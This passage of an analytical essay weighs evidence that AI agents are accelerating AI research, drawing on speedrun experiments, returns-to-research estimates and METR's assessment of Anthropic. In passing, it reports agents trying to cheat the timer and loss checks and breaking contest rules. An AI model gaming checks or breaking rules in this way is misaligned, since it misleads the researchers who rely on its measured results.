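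A loop's k can also start above 1 and then fall, which the same work calls a growth spurt. Amdahl's law and the hardware ceiling are two reasons. To illustrate Amdahl's law, suppose k starts at 1.2 and agents can improve only one part of a training run, which takes up half of the run's time. As that part gets faster, its share of the time shrinks, so the next improvement to it speeds up the whole run less. If k is proportional to that share, it falls below 1 once the part is 1.4 times as fast, when the whole run is only 1.17 times as fast.

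In the apple-picking model, feedback means that each improvement the agents find helps to build a taller next generation. The process sustains itself only if enough unpicked apples hang just above the current generation's reach, so k depends on the shape of the tree as well as on the agents.

### How much research does the next doubling take?

Forethought illustrates the threshold with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. Doubling their efficiency allows twice as many to run on the same chips, but each doubling takes more papers than the last:

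| Doubling | Researchers | Papers if the number triples | Months | Papers if it rises by half | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number of papers triples, every doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. If the number rises by half, every doubling takes 25% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total, although physical limits would stop the doublings long before that.

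The usual measure is the return to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. It is 0.63 in the slowing example and 1.7 in the accelerating one. If AI does all of the research and nothing else limits it, r takes the place of k, so the threshold is again 1. In METR's version of the Jones equation, r = 1/β, so the speedrun's two values of β, 0 and 1.9, would give r values of infinity and 0.53.

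Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for five kinds of software:

| Field | r | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.54 | 1.3–6.9 |

Only the chess estimate uses a detailed record, with about 250 measurements of the program Stockfish and the number of tests its developers ran. For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for the overall rate of progress and measured effort by the number of authors publishing on the subject. The chess interval here is calculated from the estimate's standard error of 0.15. Four of the five intervals include 1.

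Forethought extends the computer vision estimate to a range of about 1 to 4 for AI software. It multiplies by up to 2 for improvements after the main training run and perhaps by another 2 for new capabilities. Both factors are judgments, and multiplying them assumes that the gains don't overlap. Forethought then lowers the range to 0.5–2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year.

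Tadepalli separates two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. Agents must become cheaper fast enough to supply more labor, and they must learn new research tasks fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't slow the whole process. On a scale where 1 is the threshold for each condition, the central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs within plausible ranges, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

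The 1.07 comes from dividing the growth rate of efficiency, about 2.5× a year, by that of laboratory staff, about 2.4× a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the same shortcut. For chess, Erdil and colleagues found that the shortcut gives 2.4 instead of 0.83, so an estimate this close to 1 is very weak evidence about which side of the threshold the true value is on.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that such an explosion has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

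### Labor and compute

More agents may not help much if every idea needs an expensive experiment. How much they help depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often assume that it stays constant. If compute stays fixed and labor becomes s times as plentiful, research effort grows by a factor of

(γ + (1 − γ) × s^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

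where γ is the weight of compute. At σ = ½ this becomes 1 ÷ (γ + (1 − γ)/s), which is Amdahl's law with p = 1 − γ. Compute then acts like the part of a program that nobody can speed up. With equal weights for compute and labor, the results are:

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
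| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

Between ½ and 1, the formula is a softer form of Amdahl's law, with the same kind of ceiling but further away. From 1 upwards, the ceiling disappears. (At exactly 1, the formula turns into s^(1 − γ), the type that Kwa used.)

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how much compute per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If a 1% fall in the relative price of compute leads firms to use 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means labor can easily replace compute.

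They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. Testing a new idea realistically takes more compute as the leading models grow, so they divided research compute by the compute used for training. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At σ = 0, extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments. For any σ below 1 and fixed compute, an explosion is possible in their model only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises, which they consider implausible.

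The 27 yearly observations are not enough to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, so the number of large experiments each firm could run never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is also fragile, because a different calculation of compute prices lowers it to 0.89, below the threshold.

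*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models an extreme form of the bottleneck, in which experimental compute is the only input to research. If compute grows half as fast, so does the length of tasks that AI can complete. Under OpenAI's spending projections, models that succeed half the time at month-long tasks arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Better agents would bring neither a step nor a faster rate in this model, because labor has no effect on progress.

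Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles both the number of agents and the number of experiments that the same chips can run, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the bottleneck disappears. Agents might also choose experiments more carefully and stop failing ones early. Small runs can also substitute for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

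That reply depends on small experiments being informative, but many improvements that worked on small models have shrunk or vanished on larger ones. If a laboratory uses each efficiency gain to train a bigger model, tests near the size of its best model still need as much compute as before. Forethought also concedes that returns may diminish faster at a fixed scale, because researchers would no longer find new easy improvements each time models grew.

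In the speedrun, where the target stays the same, training time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.4 minutes in March 2026, so the same eight H100s could run about 30 times as many full experiments. But if each run also needs about five minutes of compilation, which the official times exclude, the increase is only about eightfold. Speeding up compilation would then save more time per experiment than speeding up training.

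## What AI agents have added to already optimized training code

AI agents have made some training code more than 50 times faster and other training code barely 1% faster. Most of the difference comes from how much work people had already put into the code.

### Speedups from slow starting code

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small network and must make the code run as fast as possible while ensuring it still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

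Both models started from the same slow code, so Opus 4's 3× speedup and Mythos Preview's 52× speedup do not multiply. If Mythos Preview had started from Opus 4's finished version and reached the same final speed, its speedup would have been 52 ÷ 3 ≈ 17×. If it had started from code close to the hardware limit, it could have gained almost nothing, however capable it was.

The test shows growing skill, because the starting code and the checks stayed the same while the score rose 17-fold in eleven months. Anthropic calls the newer model superhuman at this kind of work. The human figure only partly supports that claim, since it measures how long a person needs to reach 4×, not how far a person would get in a month.

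The test may not be able to measure much further progress. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic described its most concrete task-based evaluations, which probably include this one, as starting to "saturate".

Short tests also favor agents. In 2024, *RE-Bench* gave agents and human experts the same AI research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The apple-picking model predicts this pattern of a fast start followed by a stall.

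### Six models on the speedrun record

In July 2026, METR reported what agents could add to code that people had tuned for almost two years. It started six models from record 78 of the NanoGPT speedrun, which trained the network in 85.56 seconds. Each agent worked alone for up to five days with 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 on model calls and GPU time. METR kept the timer and the loss calculation out of the agents' reach because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task.

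METR also had to rerun the agents' code, because training times vary from run to run and an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will keep some that were only lucky. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns. The four other models made real gains, the largest being about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

At the contest's pace from January 2025 to March 2026, a 1.5% gain equals about nine days of ordinary progress. An agent that found another 1.5% every five days would outpace all the human contestants combined, but the gains kept slowing as the agents spent more.

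The older models stalled early, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were still improving after thousands of dollars. Each doubling of their spending added roughly the same speedup, which still means steeply diminishing returns. Suppose an agent gains 0.3% with each doubling and reaches 1.5% after five doublings, from $300 to $9,600. Another 1.5% would take five more doublings, bringing total spending to about $307,000. At METR's estimate of $2,500 per 1%, people would find a 1.5% speedup for $3,750.

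METR compares agents with people through the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same speedup. Below it the agent gains more for the money, and above it people do. The result depends heavily on the uncertain human price of 1%:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

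Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better setup would cut that cost a lot without much changing the horizon or the largest gain. The human contestants had far less computing power. The two METR interviewed had each spent $3,000–4,000 on GPUs across all their records, and one said ideas were the bottleneck, not compute.

### What the agents changed

METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the two best agents' changes would be acceptable in the contest. These were the larger ones, with gains from the agents' own measurements:

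| Model | Change | Gain | Maintainer's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter schedule that gives the last, long-text stage a larger share | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter attention range in the last stage | 0.6% | Acceptable, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Training past the end of the schedule until the loss meets the target | 0.55% | Rejected as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the output layer's parameters over recent training steps | 0.5% | Good |
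| GPT-5.5 | Freezing part of the network once the loss is almost at the target | 0.5% | Rejected as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster preparation of the training data | 0.4% | Good |

The maintainer would accept about 70% of the ideas, but these account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, leaving gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5% respectively. The two rejected changes depend on the exact loss target, so they would do little for a run with a different target.

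Even most of the acceptable changes were, in the maintainer's words, "mostly fiddling with knobs", and were less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely different combinations of the same few settings. The maintainer's favorite change was its new data loader. GPT-5.5 found this opportunity by checking its logs for how long each training step took, as human engineers do to find such waste.

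Some of the easy gains may already have been found. An AI had produced record 72, so the agents' starting point included earlier agent work. The models' developers also don't disclose whether they train on the speedrun. Such training would make the agents look better than they are on new problems.

METR had first tried an older starting point, the five-minute record 12, but did not count those runs because the models recalled improvements that people made after it. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that contestants had added two records later. None of the models showed any knowledge of the records after 78.

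This problem affects any test that starts from old code and measures how much of the later human progress an agent recovers. Intology's NanoGPT-Bench is one such test, and agents recovered 9.3% of the human progress. If people had cut a run from 100 seconds to 50, an agent that recovered 9.3% of the time saved would cut it to about 95 seconds.

### Agents that build on human work

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project produced larger gains on nanochat, his training project. An agent repeatedly edited the code, tested each change and kept what helped. The time to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a 1.12× speedup. A second round cut it to 1.65 hours, a further 1.09× speedup.

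The two rounds produced gains of similar size, but before the second, Karpathy pointed the agent to improvements that people had made elsewhere. The second gain therefore does not show what the agent could still find by itself. For this reason, the similar gains do not establish compounding or contradict the apple-picking model, which predicts that a second run of the same agent achieves little. The gains were probably larger than in METR's runs because fewer people had worked on nanochat than on the speedrun.

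*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that the AI company Prime Intellect ran for two weeks, one using Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. They worked on the version of the speedrun that counts training steps, where contestants may change only the optimizer, its settings and schedules, and the starting values of the parameters. Together, the agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 H200 hours.

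| Round | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, before the agents exchanged notes | 3,100 | 3,296 |
| Only new ideas allowed | No improvement | No improvement |
| Continuation | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Second continuation | 2,930 | 2,950 |

By the second continuation, human contestants had overtaken the agents with a record of 2,990 training steps. Opus 4.7 cut that to 2,930, a speedup of 1.02× if each step takes the same time, but the contest sets no limit on the time per step.

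The 2% gain was expensive. The 14,000 GPU-hours would cost $28,000 at an assumed $2 per hour, although that total covers all the rounds and Prime Intellect used computers that would otherwise have been idle.

The winning recipe relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had published during the contest. Opus 4.7 found Contra-Muon only because Prime Intellect restarted the agent after it had stopped working, which made it check for new submissions. In the round that allowed only new ideas, the agents proposed many but could not make any work.

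Some of the agents' weaknesses were more in method than in ideas. They did not always retune the learning rate when they tried a new optimizer, so they may have discarded good options. Poor tuning also makes baselines look weak in research papers. The agents also kept adding components and rarely tested whether the old ones still helped. When Opus 4.7 removed parts one at a time and retuned some settings, it saved about 20 training steps, a third of its lead over the human record.

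The agents were not fully autonomous either. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also to respond when an agent broke the rules or fixated on one method. In the first round, Opus 4.7 was idle for about 22 hours because it kept stopping to ask for directions, against its instructions.

### Do newer models get further?

Prime Intellect's later comparison, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, covers 153 autonomous runs on the same version of the contest. It gives each model's best result both in training steps and as a share of the gap between the starting point and the human record. These figures imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600. The starting point is already close to the 3,325 steps that Muon needed in the work on Hyperball.

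| Model | Best after 24 hours | Best overall | Days of agent time | Speedup over the start | Share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 1.02 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 1.08 | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 1.09 | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 1.12 | 52% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 1.13 | 54% |
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 1.21 | 82% |

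This is the best public evidence for repeated efficiency gains. Each model had about three days, and Opus 5 ended 3% below Opus 4.8. If Opus 5 had started from Opus 4.8's version and reached the same result, it would have added a 1.03× speedup. By the same calculation, Fable 5 would have added a further 1.07× speedup over Opus 5's result.

Part of Fable 5's lead comes from its longer run. After 24 hours it was only about 1% ahead of Opus 5. It saved 280 training steps on the first day and 284 over the following week or so, or about 37 a day. Opus 4.8 slowed down less, from 110 steps saved on the first day to about 81 a day over the next two days. Results also depend on the software around the model. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with one agent program and 2,974 with another, and that 44-step gap is larger than the gap between its better result and Opus 5's.

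No model beat the human record. A model that knew the methods behind the record, from its training data or the web, could have closed part of the gap without discovering anything. GPT-5.5 did better in the earlier experiment, where it could use human submissions and the other agent's notes. It reached 2,950 there, compared with 3,234 in a run of about a day here. GPT-5.5 also had much more time in the earlier experiment, so human help explains only part of the difference.

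### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, METR investigated how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic, which the results of agents working alone on a contest don't show. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the main finding, which is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

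The measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimates for progress since October 2025, relative to March 2024–October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace relative to before |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Other ways to analyze the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9× |
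| With models from all developers | 1.4× |
| Values that would not surprise METR | About 1.3–3× |

METR has two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4×. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If the pace is 1.9×, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7×. If the pace is 1.4×, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3×. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

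Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The redactions matter most for the forecast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't tell how closely METR could examine limits such as the number of large experiments Anthropic's chips can run.

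According to Benzinga, Anthropic wrote as recently as August that AI did not yet make its research twice as fast, though it was less sure of this than before. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because research speed and the growth of benchmark scores are different quantities.

### From capability to training efficiency

METR's estimate measures how fast models become more capable, not how fast training becomes more efficient. More training compute, better data, and better post-training methods also make models more capable. The pace of capability gains could therefore double even if kernels and optimizers improved no faster than before.

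Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what the doubling implies for all software improvements together. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", meaning every improvement that gets a better model from the same compute. Measured in doublings per year, the two add up:

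growth in capability = growth in compute + growth in compute multipliers

Suppose compute and compute multipliers each contribute 1.5 doublings a year, for a total of 3. To reach 6 with unchanged growth in compute, multipliers must contribute 4.5, three times as much as before. If compute instead contributes 1 doubling and multipliers 2, multipliers must rise to 5, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra's estimate is 2.5–3×, widened to 2–3× because AI may not account for the whole acceleration.

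If researchers' labor and experimental compute matter equally to software progress, and compute for experiments grows as before, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labor. Making software progress 2–3 times as fast then requires 4–9 times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra also notes that Anthropic's staff report a gain of about 12× from internal models.

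Kwa calculated from Anthropic's code output that the productivity gain was at most 2.8× for the second quarter of 2026. Models improved between then and October, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference. Cotra's method also squares any error in the assumed pace. If the pace for compute multipliers were 1.4×, the required gain in labor would be only 2×, before any adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find.

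### A faster rate or several steps?

Of the findings so far, METR's assessment is the strongest evidence for a rate multiplier, but it covers only one year. Anthropic made 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old pace in that year, but a single jump worth 0.9 years, followed by a year at the old pace, would have produced the same total.

The shape of the curve during the year helps distinguish a one-time jump from a faster rate of improvement. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with an otherwise unchanged trend. The scores of unreleased internal models are evidence against a single jump, because they continue to rise faster than the old trend. But a quick series of jumps, each from a new internal model, would look much the same as a faster rate.

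Only a halt in new models could distinguish the two explanations, but Anthropic's models kept improving throughout the year. Even with a halt, a slowdown would not prove that the gains had come in steps, because according to Cotra's argument, a constant gain in labor can't sustain a faster pace either.

### Choosing better experiments

If the number of experiments limits progress, an agent adds little by working faster but can still help by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The tested model decides which experiments to run and draws conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model. A run ends after 40 H100-hours of compute or 120 hours of elapsed time.

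The score is a compute multiplier relative to the best human expert on each task, so a model that reaches the same result with half the experimental compute has a multiplier of 2. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3× (95% confidence interval 1.15–4.37×), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. At that multiplier, it would need about 17 H100-hours to match a result that took the best expert 40.

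If experiments were the only input to research, a multiplier of 2.3 would make progress 2.3 times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally, better choices alone would make it √2.3 ≈ 1.5 times as fast. Provided the skill carries over to a laboratory's larger experiments, either gain would apply to hard improvements as well as easy ones, so it would multiply the rate of progress.

The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, so the newest models reach a given result much sooner. But the final score after the whole budget has kept doubling every 14.6 months. The two rates probably differ because scores rise slowly late in a run, so even a slightly higher score corresponds to a lot of extra compute, as do small differences in loss between optimizers.

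Anthropic tested models' research judgment by taking 129 moments at which researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asking models for a better next step. Another model, which knew how each session had ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the human choice in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. Because Anthropic had picked moments where the human choice was poor, the results are evidence of improvement between models but not that the models have better judgment than researchers.

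In another experiment, agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weakest and the best possible result in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, as often happens with improvements to training.

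### Small gains alone and large gains with people

Agents working on their own improved the speedrun by 1.5%, but Anthropic's progress appears to have doubled. One reason for the difference is that Anthropic's researchers still choose the problems and judge the results, while models do much of the work in between. Anthropic writes that its models still have large gaps in their ability to choose goals. METR's runs did not include this combination of human direction and fast execution, which could produce much larger gains than either alone.

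A laboratory also has more unexplored work than a contest with one small network and a fixed target. Each new model needs new training tasks, data and infrastructure, and the agents' 52× speedup on slow code suggests they are most useful where nobody has optimized yet. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better than the ones METR tested on the speedrun. According to Brunborg's list, other contestants soon found much larger gains after record 78 than METR's agents had found.

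To test directly whether agents' gains come in repeated steps, researchers could have an agent work on tuned code until it stops finding improvements, run the agent again with the same budget, and then give the final code to a newer model. If gains do come in steps, the second run should add little and the newer model should add more. None of the runs above did this without new human ideas arriving in between.
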